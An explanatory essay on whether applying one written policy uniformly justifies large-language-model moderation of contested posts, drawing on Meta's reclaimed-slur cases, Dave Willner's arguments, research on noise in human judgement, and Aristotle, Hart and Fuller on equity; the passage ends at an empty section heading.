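# Does applying one written rule to everyone justify automated decisions on contested speech?

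## How platforms decide about contested posts

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform removes, limits or leaves alone. Large platforms do this using a written policy that tells moderators or AI models what to do with which content. Much of the work is routine, because hardly anyone defends spam or fraud. A post is contested when informed people acting in good faith disagree about whether it should stay up. For years companies paid thousands of reviewers to settle such cases. In 2026 they began handing much of that work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One argument for the change is consistency, which means giving the same result to cases that are alike in the respects the policy names. People disagree about whether consistency is enough to justify the decisions.

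### One post and five reviewers

In November 2021 an Instagram account about queer life in Arab culture published pictures that each showed an Arabic word people use to demean men they see as effeminate. The caption explained the words in Arabic and English. The person who wrote it had been called one of these words, did not endorse their use, and wanted to reclaim them. Reclaiming a slur means using it as a member of the group it targets, to weaken its power to hurt. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) records what followed. The Board is a panel of outside members set up by Meta, which owns Instagram, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

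Within three hours, two users had reported the post, one for nudity or sexual activity and the other for sexual solicitation. Each report went to a different frontline moderator, a reviewer who sorts large numbers of posts by the written policy with little or no discretion. The moderator who handled the nudity report left the post up. The one who handled the solicitation report removed it, but as hate speech. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Another user then reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it, and a fifth upheld the removal on a second appeal. All five were fluent in Arabic. Three thought the post broke the hate speech policy and two let it stand, though the first of those two was reviewing a nudity complaint and may not have considered slurs.

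The author appealed to the Oversight Board. Before the Board had chosen the case, a Meta employee happened to notice the removal and asked for another review. This process, called escalation, passes a hard case from frontline review to specialists who may weigh context and purpose. Meta's internal team found no violation and restored the post. The Board still took the case, and in June 2022 it overturned the original removal. It was uneasy that the restoration had depended partly on luck, since Meta's staff are much less likely to come across a post that is not in English, or one from a community with few members inside the company.

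Nobody could explain why three moderators had made the wrong decision, because Meta does not ask its reviewers to record their reasons. Meta prohibits slurs and keeps lists of them for each "market", a combination of country and language. Its policy allows people to use a slur to describe themselves or in an empowering way, or to quote one in order to condemn it, if they make their intent clear. The Board held that this user had plainly done so. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed one of the words behind the removal and removed it from the Arabic list, but kept it on the list for the Maghreb.

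Such removals have continued. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts that Meta took down in 2025, including a Greek drag performer's description of herself, an affectionate use of "cholo" between friends in Ecuador, and a Hindi video about a Dalit revolutionary whose name includes a caste term. Meta restored all five after the Board asked about them.

### Rules, standards and discretion

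Anyone who drafts a policy has to choose between rules and standards, a distinction legal theorists explain with speed limits. A legislature that wants safe driving can forbid speeds above 50 mph, which is a rule because it fixes the result in advance from listed facts. It can instead forbid driving at an unreasonable speed, which is a standard because it names a value or purpose and leaves the decider to apply it. A police officer needs only a speed reading to enforce the rule, but may have to weigh fog, an empty road or a passenger in labour to enforce the standard.

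In *Bending the Rules*, a study of Facebook's hate-speech policy, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) treat rules and standards as two ends of a scale, since most real directives mix them. They insist that the choice between them is political because it determines who holds power. Whoever drafts a rule makes the important choices in advance, so the people who apply it have a nearly mechanical task. A standard leaves those choices to the enforcer, who then has discretion, the freedom to choose among results that the written policy leaves open. On a platform, rules therefore concentrate power in the policy department, while standards pass a good deal of it to whoever reviews the post.

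People can foresee how a rule will apply to them, and outsiders can check whether the enforcer followed it. But a rule also catches some conduct that its drafters did not want to forbid and misses some that they did, and people who know exactly what it forbids can stay just within it. A standard fits individual cases better and copes with situations that nobody foresaw, but its application is harder to predict and it leaves more room for the decider's private sympathies. It also requires a longer explanation, as Keydar and colleagues note, because someone who balances several values has to say which ones and why.

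Meta's policy on slurs combines a strict rule with an exception that requires judgement. The rule is a list of forbidden words, and a word is either on the list or not. Keydar and colleagues count specific exceptions as another mark of rules, and they are right about the form. But deciding whether a post uses a slur "in an empowering way" requires judging what the speaker is doing with the word. In the Arabic case, that judgement fell to frontline moderators, who have the least discretion of anyone in the system.

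### What the policy should say, and whether a post falls under it

People who argue about a removal may disagree about what the policy should say, for example whether a platform should permit reclaimed slurs at all. Or they may accept the policy and disagree about whether the post falls under it. The two disputes are easily confused. The Board found it easy to decide how the policy applied to the Arabic post. It was harder to decide what the policy should permit, because people the Board consulted warned that some audiences will still hear a slur as a slur, whatever the speaker intends.

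In *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Feerst warns, "Don't confuse a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". People mostly agree on whether a picture shows a dog or a muffin, so it makes sense to measure a machine's accuracy and try to improve it. There is no such agreed answer to measure against when the question is whether a post is hate speech, which Feerst says even well-meaning civic groups define differently. If fifty people cannot agree on whether a post breaks a rule, or on whether the rule should exist, automation produces the same disputed results faster and in greater volume.

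This is a strong argument against expecting better technology to settle what a policy should say. It is weaker once a company has adopted a definition, because there is often an answer to whether a post meets it. But when the policy uses words such as "empowering" or "inherently offensive", a reader must decide part of what the drafters left undecided in order to apply it.

### From fifty words to sixteen hundred

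Facebook opened in 2004 without a clear policy on content. As it grew, it assembled a moderation team in 2009 to write one, and it published its first Community Standards in 2011. The hate-speech section, whose history Keydar and colleagues have traced, was then about 50 words long. In it, the company asked users for "mutual respect" and forbade them to single out individuals by race, religion, sex, disability and a few other traits. The section was a broad standard, or close to one, and it left nearly all the hard choices to whoever enforced it.

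The section had about 300 words by May 2018 and about 1,600 by the end of 2024. Some of the early growth may have been disclosure more than new regulation, since Facebook added its internal instructions for moderators to the public text in April 2018. But the character of the policy also changed as its drafters broke "hate speech" into smaller terms and defined each of them. They listed forbidden comparisons, including those of particular peoples to particular animals, and specified which curses count as attacks. They also sorted violations into tiers of severity and added exceptions, such as one for attacks on groups described as having committed violent or sexual crimes.

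Public pressure, national laws, the Oversight Board's recommendations and the volume of content all contributed to these revisions. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter. No company could give each dispute the individual hearing that a court provides; Feerst remarks that the cost "would bankrupt us all". So platforms use cheaper ways of deciding, often relying on contractors in low-wage countries who may get little training.

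Outsourcing very probably pushed the policy towards rules as well. A small team in one office can work from a phrase like "mutual respect" and talk through its doubts, but a company that wants the same result from thousands of reviewers at outside firms on several continents has to write down what it wants. Consistent with this, Meta told the Oversight Board that it kept its internal guidance only in English, even for people reviewing Arabic posts, to "ensure standardized global enforcement". The Board doubted that this helped accuracy, because the instructions often depend on features of American English that Arabic does not share.

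In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would replace its fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users attach context to posts. Meta would also rely more on users' reports and search less actively for violations. It dropped several restrictions on what people may say about immigration and gender, and the section of its rules by then renamed "hateful conduct" shrank to roughly 1,300 words. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the rules had grown too complicated to enforce and that the company was removing too much legitimate political debate.

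Keydar and colleagues argue that this was not much of a retreat from rules. The text is still about twenty-five times as long as in 2011 and consists of definitions, examples and exceptions. Some of the new passages add exceptions, for instance for talk of excluding people by sex from bathrooms or similar single-sex settings, such as certain schools and military roles. Meta had mainly changed its mind about what the policy should say, and had not gone back to relying on reviewers' own sense of what is respectful.

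### Three kinds of automation

Platforms automated parts of this work long before language models. The oldest method is matching. Engineers compile a list of forbidden words or a store of known images, and software checks new posts against it. Matching can find copies of a video of a mass shooting, including slightly altered ones, and anyone can see why it flagged a post. Word lists, however, have the faults of a rigid rule. They miss deliberate misspellings, and they flag a post about car transmissions for using mechanics' slang that is also a slur for transgender people. A word list would have flagged the Arabic post for the very words it was written to explain.

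Classifiers are statistical models that learn patterns from thousands of posts that people have labelled as violating or not violating. A classifier can then recognise an antisemitic message that contains no forbidden word, from the way "global bankers" appears next to certain stereotypes. It outputs a degree of confidence, and the company decides what to do with it. Feerst describes a platform that bans nudity but allows breastfeeding. Its system might block an image if it is more than 95% confident that the image shows a nipple and more than 80% confident that it shows no baby, and it might send doubtful images to a person.

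A classifier of this sort uses moderators' past decisions, rather than the policy, to predict what they would do, so it reproduces their habits. If Meta had trained a classifier on the five reviews of the Arabic post, most of them would have taught it to remove the post. Training examples also go out of date. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Oversight Board asked Meta to audit the training data behind its hateful-conduct systems and update it periodically.

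A company can give a language model the text of its policy as an instruction, add a post, and ask whether the post breaks the policy. This method is known as policy-as-prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) is an early public description of it. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples by hand. GPT‑4, then OpenAI's leading model, labels the same examples from the guideline without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the guideline, rewrite it, and repeat the test until they are satisfied. OpenAI said that this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. It also promised more consistent labels, because people interpret long policies differently and take time to learn new versions. The company acknowledged that the model might carry biases from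 its training, and it wanted people to keep checking the results.

In practice the methods overlap. OpenAI suggested using GPT‑4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier, which would imitate a language model instead of a moderator. Meta's language models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. A company can therefore use a language model without relying on the written policy alone.

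Keydar and colleagues argue that language models bring discretion back into content moderation after a decade of efforts to remove it. Even when the policy consists of rules, the model responds to context in ways that no drafter specified, as if it were applying a standard.

Automation also shapes the decisions that people still make. In a case about an Argentine poem containing reclaimed slurs, Meta's software picked out one image from a set, and the human reviewer saw only that image and removed it. A second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. The Oversight Board reports that Meta's policy experts reversed it when they looked at the post again with all its images.

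### How far the change has gone

Zuckerberg told the US Congress in March 2021 that AI already accounted for more than 95% of the hate speech Facebook took down. In 2026, language models started to take over the reviews that earlier systems had left to people.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years, each only once it had consistently outperformed existing methods. The company said it would rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, and the Community Standards would not change. Meta said that AI "helps us apply it more consistently across billions of pieces of content", referring to human judgement, and does not replace that judgement. The announcement focused on scams, impersonation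 and sexual solicitation, where there is little dispute about what the policy should say. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models and named Accenture among the firms that had supplied moderators.

The reported pace is much faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over half of the review requests that used to go to people. Meta's plan, as summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), was to reach 90% by the end of 2026, but only for certain types of content. Some accounts omit that limit. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), for example, applies the 90% to content review as a whole. The Financial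 Times's sources said the aim was to save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied this and pointed to quality, citing tests in which the models made fewer errors than people, while some Meta employees complained of wrongful removals.

TikTok has moved in the same direction. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them by automated detection. That figure covers all types of removals and software, so it does not show how many contested posts a language model decided. Meta's 50% figure does not single out contested posts either.

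Even long-standing critics now treat automated moderation as permanent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, argued at the start of the pandemic in 2020 that it must be temporary. The group's writers York and McSherry (2026) now concede that it is permanent in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. The debate has shifted to what could make automated decisions legitimate. When employees' complaints about the new systems reached the press in November, Meta answered that "everyone on our platforms is subject to the same set of rules" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

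Defenders of automated decisions argue that one written policy, applied the same way to every post, is fairer than the varying intuitions of thousands of moderators. Some critics reply that telling a reclaimed slur from an insult takes judgement that people cannot fully put into words, so no written policy can contain it. Others argue that a platform owes a human decision to anyone whose speech it restricts, however well the machine performs. Some laws already require this on appeal. Still others think consistency is the wrong goal, because a platform can apply an unjust policy equally to everyone.

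## The case for applying one written policy to everyone

Dave Willner was on Facebook's original moderation team and helped write the company's first content policies. He later ran trust and safety, the department that deals with abuse of a service, at OpenAI. In *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, a talk at Harvard, Willner (2024) argued that platforms moderate badly mainly because they sort posts badly, and that language models can sort them better than people can. He has since co-founded Zentropi, which develops AI tools for classifying content, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But he had spent about sixteen years trying to make moderation work, and research on other professions supports much of his account of how people fail at it.

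### Values and sorting

Willner distinguishes values, meaning what a policy should say, from classification, meaning deciding whether a post falls under it. Most public argument is about values. He compares it to a nuclear power plant's board spending its meeting on the colour of a new bicycle shed, because anyone can have an opinion about colours but few people understand reactor safety. Users will not benefit from a platform's values, however good, if reviewers cannot sort posts according to them.

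Willner's examples are policies that are easy to state and hard to carry out. He sees no major policy question in whether mothers may post breastfeeding photographs, but Facebook struggled to separate those photographs consistently from other nudity. Most people would also want Facebook to allow photographs that have won a Pulitzer Prize, such as the one of a girl hurt in a napalm attack in Vietnam, but a moderator can do that only by knowing which photographs have won. Willner also finds it intuitive to let members of a community use slurs they have reclaimed, but the reviewer has to know who belongs to the community and whom they are addressing.

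The slurs are a less clear example than the photographs, because a reviewer who decides whether a use is "empowering" also decides part of what the policy permits. A law professor in Willner's audience argued that applying broad rules is "normative all the way down". Willner agreed that no clean line separates values from implementation. He claimed only that following instructions is partly a technical task, which people can do well or badly whatever the instructions are, and that doing it badly causes much of the present trouble. The rest of his case requires only this narrower claim, which is easier to defend.

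### Half-remembered rules

Willner estimates that moderators will use perhaps five or six pages of a policy. Most people cannot work from a hundred-page document while making a thousand decisions a day, especially one that keeps changing. They read the rules once, apply them a few times, and then rely on a rough version they remember, which is good enough to keep them out of trouble with their boss. When the policy changes, the version they remember lags behind. A day after deciding a case, they usually cannot say why they decided it as they did.

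Moderators also lack a shared common sense to fill gaps in the rules. When Facebook first outsourced the review of nudity to India, its rules listed particular things to remove, along with anything else that was "sexually explicit". The reviewers immediately began removing pictures of people kissing and holding hands, because they understood the phrase differently than the drafters did.

One of Willner's examples comes from building databases of known child sexual abuse images, which platforms use to find copies. Twelve full-time Facebook employees had spent a year reporting such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. Willner's team asked them to sort material into what they would and would not report, without talking to each other. They "could only agree about 40% of the time", according to the edited text of the talk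 that Iyer (2024) published in *Transcript*. Willner adds that most other areas are worse.

Willner does not explain how he calculated the 40% figure, but it cannot be the average agreement between pairs of reviewers. Twelve reviewers form 66 pairs. When there are only two possible answers, agreement is lowest if the reviewers split six against six on every item. Even then, 15 pairs on each side would agree, which is 30 of 66, or about 45%. Perhaps Willner meant that all twelve gave the same answer on 40% of the items.

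That would be a much milder result than it sounds. Suppose each person independently gave the usual answer 93% of the time. All twelve would then agree on only about 42% of items, although any two would agree on 87%. Willner also does not say how many items the team used or whether it chose difficult ones. The exercise therefore does not support his summary, "No consensus". It does suggest that a year's practice and a serious subject were not enough to make reviewers decide alike. Even if any two reviewers agreed on 87% of items, choosing one over the other would change the result for about one item in eight.

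### How much other professionals disagree

Researchers who study judgement use "noise" to mean unwanted variation among decisions that should be the same, and "bias" to mean error that leans in one direction on average. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that organisations worry about bias and overlook noise, although both add to the total error in the same way.

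In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman described to Nesterak an audit that measures noise. An organisation gives the same realistic case to employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise answer, and looks at how much the answers vary. It does not have to know the correct answer, because judgements that vary widely cannot all be right. This makes the method useful for contested posts, where people may never agree on the correct answer. But an audit that found no noise would show only that the reviewers agreed with each other, and they could all be wrong.

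The best-known audit took place at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same cases. Kahneman explains in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) that the measure is the difference between two underwriters' premiums, divided by their average. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* discusses quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average. The median difference between pairs of underwriters was also 55%. For claims adjusters it was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When asked how much variation they would expect among experts, 828 senior executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10%.

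Judges have far more training and authority than moderators, and they disagree too. In an experiment reported in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), fifty federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont read identical presentence reports, which describe a defendant and the crime, and wrote down the sentences they would impose. Twenty of the reports came from real cases chosen to represent the courts' ordinary business. In one of these cases, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all.

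Judges with long experience disagreed as much as the others. The courts could not have solved the problem by making allowances for a few hard-liners, because almost every judge was relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, an article summarising the book, call this variation "pattern noise" and say it is often the largest kind of noise. It reflects people's own values and preferences, so one would also expect to find it among moderators who judge political or religious insults.

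The experiment may overstate the practical effect, since the judges were sentencing people they had not met and parole would have narrowed the differences. But the choice of judge could still make a large difference. In the case with the widest range, the defendant could have sought parole after one year under the mildest sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest.

Written rules can reduce such differences among people. The United States adopted binding sentencing guidelines in 1984, which became advisory in 2005. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise then returned to roughly its earlier level and that judges were happier. He attributes judges' resistance to the guidelines to a tradition in which an experienced person who knows all the circumstances decides what is just. In an interview with Frueh (2022), he doubted that knowing the circumstances helps as much as judges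 think. He thinks a decision-maker should be free to act on a single fact that settles the matter, which he calls a deal-breaker. But beyond a small amount of information, he thinks further details are likely to receive too much weight and make the decision worse.

This seriously challenges the view that more context always improves a decision about a post, but it does not justify removing context in general. In the Arabic case, the speaker's purpose was decisive, and a reviewer who looked only at the words would have missed it.

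### Experts and formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts with statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A clinician forms an overall judgement of a person's case, while a formula combines a few recorded facts in the same way every time. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as success in training, return to crime and recovery from mental illness. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues later combined 136 studies on health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

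A newer example concerns bail, where a judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial in jail. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) describes research by Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The strictest judges could have used the algorithm to jail as many people as before with a 75.8% greater reduction in crime, or to jail fewer than half as many people with the same reduction in crime.

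In all this work, the researchers could check predictions against later events, such as whether a patient recovered. No later event reveals whether a post was hate speech, so the research cannot show that a machine judges contested posts better than people do. It does show that skilled people often combine the same facts differently on different days, which makes them less accurate. A company that has fixed its definition of hate speech has reason to worry that people applying it will lose accuracy in the same way.

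### What users would gain

Partridge and Eldridge worked from the principle that "the defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge he gets". Defenders of a uniform policy want platforms to follow the same principle. The handling of the Arabic post did not meet that standard. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that public agencies can use algorithms to prevent this kind of unequal treatment because they eliminate noise, though he grants that algorithms can also encode discrimination. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, warns that Sunstein's position needs important empirical and technical qualifications. A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same input, but a company would have to test whether its language model does.

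Predictable decisions also let people know in advance what they may post, because a written policy is a reliable guide only if reviewers follow it. Willner imagines going further, with a text box that would discuss a draft with its writer before publication, though he concedes this may be "creepy".

But users can only rely on rules they can see, and Willner undermined this argument. When an audience member remarked that policies are often broad and high-level, he replied that this was true of the standards most companies publish, which are "basically like PR for what the actual rules are". The actual rules are far more detailed, and a language model needs that detail too. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, advise policy writers to define every important term, split broad prohibitions into narrow categories, and list what each category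 excludes before what it includes. They concede that the resulting documents can be so repetitive that people find them hard to read.

Facebook showed in 2018 that a company can publish its internal instructions. Publication makes evasion easier, and a member of Willner's audience worried that people would keep probing the system until they had changed what it permits. Willner answered that most such systems do not learn from the posts they judge unless their designers allow it, and that platforms will face these attacks in any case. That is a fair reply about probing, but a company that applies secret instructions uniformly still treats its users alike without telling them the rules.

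Unlike older systems, a language model can also give a reason for each decision. A classifier's confidence score gives the user nothing to dispute. A company can instruct a language model to name the clause it applied and explain how the post meets it, and can store the answer. Willner thinks it makes no practical difference whether this is real reasoning, because the answers are "reason shaped" and that is enough for a policy writer who wants to improve the text. He once asked a model about a label he thought was mistaken, and its answer fitted the policy text better than his own reasoning had.

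The model's explanation may not describe what actually produced the decision, but the user can still compare it with the policy. If the explanation cites a ban on insulting a group, and the post quotes the insult to condemn it, anyone can point to the exception for condemnation. The person who wrote the Arabic post could not do this, because the reviewers left no reasons to challenge.

### Biases that stay the same

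Willner accepts that language models will be biased. He argues that a platform can at least study one model's biases, whereas human moderators each have their own and keep leaving. At Airbnb, where he also worked, outsourced trust and safety staff stayed for about nine months on average. By the time a company understood how its moderators treated a particular dialect or religion, it would have different moderators.

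Kahneman made a similar argument to Frueh. He said that noise hides the biases in human judgement, while a biased algorithm repeats its error until the pattern becomes visible. In his view, the algorithm's owner can then correct it more easily than a person's habits. People are biased too, he said, since algorithms learn their biases from them. In his example, a system that measures crime by counting arrests will reproduce the racial bias in those arrests.

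If a model misreads affectionate slurs in one dialect, it will do so for every speaker of that dialect, whereas a varied group of moderators might have let some of the posts stand. A fixed bias is an advantage only when the company tests the results for different groups and acts on what it finds, or gives outsiders the data to do so. Willner argues that uniform decisions make this work possible.

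### Sparing the moderators

Moderators also have a stake in how these decisions are made. The violence and abuse they see can traumatise them, and much of the other material is so dull that Willner compares the work to watching television static and waiting for something to appear. Consistency also requires them to set aside their own moral feelings about the posts, which are often strong, and apply someone else's morality. Willner describes this as demoralising and unavoidable.

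He supports better pay, breaks and counselling, but likens them to "engineering a better radiation suit" when a robot could do the work. Critics often ask platforms to hire moderators who know the culture concerned. He argues that, in practice, this means recruiting the people hateful speech injures to spend their days reading it.

Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* agrees that moderation psychologically damages many workers, but points out that AI does not entirely remove people's exposure to disturbing material. It cites a January 2023 *Time* investigation into a firm in Kenya that labelled tens of thousands of pieces of text for OpenAI, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. People had to read this material so that software could learn to recognise it and OpenAI could keep it out of its products. A company can reuse those labels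 many times, so total exposure may still fall sharply, though this does not help the labellers.

The argument that automation spares moderators from harm is strongest for material that is rarely contested, such as films of killings or child abuse. A quarrel over whether a joke insults a religion is seldom traumatic to read in the same way. Companies could automate decisions on the worst material and keep people for disputes about meaning. Willner's point about enlisting the targets of hatred would still apply to some of those disputes. Moderators who lose their jobs may also not feel that automation has spared them harm.

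### The reviewer whom a model would replace

The best argument for uniformity is that frontline moderators rarely exercise the judgement that critics of automation value. These critics tend to compare the machine with a thoughtful person who knows the culture, has time to consider the context, and can bend a rule that would do harm. Frontline moderators are tired and often badly paid, they make hundreds of decisions in a shift, and their employer forbids them to use that kind of judgement. Moderators who follow the policy are already doing what a machine would do, and those who depart from it give users a stranger's private opinion without reasons.

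Supporters of automated decisions can also use a common criticism of noise reduction in their favour. Arnold Kling, in a review of *Noise* for Econlib, objects that tight rules drive away the open-minded people an organisation most needs, and Kahneman concedes to Frueh that uniform procedures can demoralise those who follow them. But Kling concludes that reducing noise means "asking humans to behave more like machines", and that computers are better at it. Platforms have asked human moderators to work this way for more than a decade.

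Early evidence on performance fits the comparison. Willner says that he and a few engineers at OpenAI needed only a week or two to get GPT-4, working from a written policy, to match his decisions more than 90% of the time. That figure measures agreement with one expert, on posts he does not describe. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 performed about as well as people with light training, and worse than experienced, well-trained moderators. Platforms mostly employed lightly trained reviewers, though they could have employed better ones. Willner expected later models to outperform people even at their best, and was "positive" they would outperform people under actual working conditions, which he said was not a high target.

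However, moderators' working conditions are partly the platforms' own choice. Just Security notes that companies could have hired moderators directly, paid them properly and offered them careers, but declined to for fifteen years. A company that made the job bad cannot treat the resulting mistakes as proof of how well people can moderate. Willner answers that the industry has spent nearly two decades and billions of dollars trying to improve human moderation, and that no sum would have bought a result everyone liked. He may well be right about the billions of routine decisions, but contested posts are far fewer, and a platform could afford to give more of them to specialists. Meta's internal team restored the Arabic post once it looked at it, and fatigue among frontline workers is no reason to replace that team.

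Willner would still involve people, but he expects them to move from labelling posts to checking the models' work. He knows of no category of decision that a machine should never make, and he cares most about which method does the least harm to the people affected. He told his audience that European rules requiring human involvement rest on an assumption he thinks is wrong, that a human answer will be "better, more fulfilling and more correct".

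### Vague words and sharper disputes

People write on social media for readers who share their context, and moderators usually do not, which limits how well anyone can sort posts. Willner says that if one person calls another an elephant, it may mean old, fat, wise or Republican, and only their relationship can settle which. A longer policy cannot supply that knowledge. Willner also advises policy writers to avoid questions about what a user intended, because moderators cannot see intent. Yet Meta's exception for slurs depends on the user having made their intent clear. A platform that followed his advice strictly would make more uniform decisions, but it would have to drop the exception that protected the Arabic post.

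Two years later, in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) reports that models such as CoPE, which he built with Samidh Chakrabarti, can now follow a policy that its author can change just by editing the text. But he draws the boundary more exactly than before, limiting this claim to categories "where humans can achieve reasonable agreement on what a policy means". Highly subjective categories may fall outside that boundary, and a test such as "this feels creepy" may be too vague for a machine to apply.

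That limit excludes fewer contested posts than it seems to, because people who disagree about whether a platform should ban comparisons of immigrants to insects may still agree on whether a given post makes one. Willner's method helps much less when people disagree about a word such as "empowering". The drafters can replace the word with a list of observable facts, which makes decisions more uniform but also changes what the policy permits.

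Willner expects better sorting to cause more fights over values. While reviewers apply a policy erratically, its exact wording decides fewer cases than its critics suppose, but once a model applies it faithfully, every clause takes full effect and is worth fighting over. The law professor noted that courts settle disputes only as long as people trust the process, and asked what would make such decisions legitimate. Willner agreed that uniform application does not answer the question. He thought AI might help collect users' views on broad principles, but he doubted that any consensus process could keep up with the detailed wording, because platforms must keep revising it in response to attacks.

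## The case for human judgement that cannot be written down

Willner expects drafters to keep rewording their policies for as long as people find ways around them. A much older tradition in philosophy and law holds that no rewording can make a policy complete, because good judgement about particular cases always goes beyond any text. If so, a company that applies its written policy uniformly still needs someone with judgement to supply what the policy leaves out. The tradition contains several distinct arguments, and not all of them imply that this someone must be human.

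### Equity

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that people praise judges both for being just and for being equitable, which means fair in a way that departs from the letter of the law. He asks how both can be good if they differ, and answers that equity is a kind of justice that corrects the law. Every law is general, but on some matters no general statement can be right in every case. The lawmaker settles for what is usually right, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle does not blame the lawmaker, because practical life is too irregular to allow anything better.

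When the law goes wrong in this way, he thinks the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been present and known the facts. He compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone.

The Hindi video that Meta removed, about a Dalit revolutionary whose name includes a caste term, fits this description well. Whoever banned the term as a slur is unlikely to have wanted to stop people from naming him. A reviewer who restores the video corrects the policy in a way its drafters would accept.

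Equity in this sense depends on knowing what the drafters would have wanted. That is often clear when they overlooked something, but less clear when they disagreed or deliberately left a question open. Aristotle claims only that the list of exceptions will never be complete, not that an exception can't be written down. Once a case has come up, the drafters can add an exception for it, which is partly how Facebook's hate-speech policy grew so long. That the list will never be complete is a reason to give someone the authority to correct the policy, but it does not by itself show that correcting it requires a skill that cannot be put into words.

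### Vehicles in the park

The best-known modern version of the dispute comes from the British legal philosopher Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a law that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The law plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can simply apply the word in the core, but has to consider what the rule is for when a case falls in the penumbra.

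Platforms divide their work in roughly this way when they let frontline moderators or software handle the clear cases and escalate the doubtful ones. The American legal philosopher Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought the division failed even for clear cases. He asked whether the rule would forbid local patriots from putting a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

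Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller used the truck to show that the language of a rule can never settle a case by itself. Schauer points out that the truck, unlike the bicycle, is not a borderline case. A working truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it belongs in Hart's core if anything does, yet it is far from plain that the park should exclude it. Fuller's explanation is that people can exclude a noisy car "without thinking" because it would defeat any purpose the rule might have, whether that is quiet or the safety of people out for a stroll, so they are relying on the purpose even when they do not notice it.

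He gave a second example, a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who has nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and let the passenger go would really be unfaithful to the law.

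The Arabic post described earlier displayed slurs, much as Fuller's patriots wanted to display the truck. The words were on Meta's list, so the post fell within the core of the rule, but removing it defeated the rule's purpose. Someone who posts an antisemitic message without using any forbidden word is like the man with the pillow, because both do what the rule was meant to prevent but fall outside its wording.

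Hart's partial answer, according to teaching notes from Pomona College, was that doubt about some applications of a law does not make the law doubtful in general, and that most laws are easy enough to follow because they usually apply clearly. Drafters can also write a rule's purpose into its text, as Meta did when it allowed people to quote a slur in order to condemn it. Fuller's examples are therefore decisive against a word list, but much weaker against a reader, human or machine, who considers the rule's purpose.

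People can also disagree about a rule's purpose. The residents who oppose the memorial think the truck is an eyesore, and may say the rule exists to keep the park attractive. Many contested posts raise the same problem. People disagree about what the ban on slurs is meant to achieve, so telling a reviewer to follow its purpose does not help until someone has decided what that purpose is.

### "I know it when I see it"

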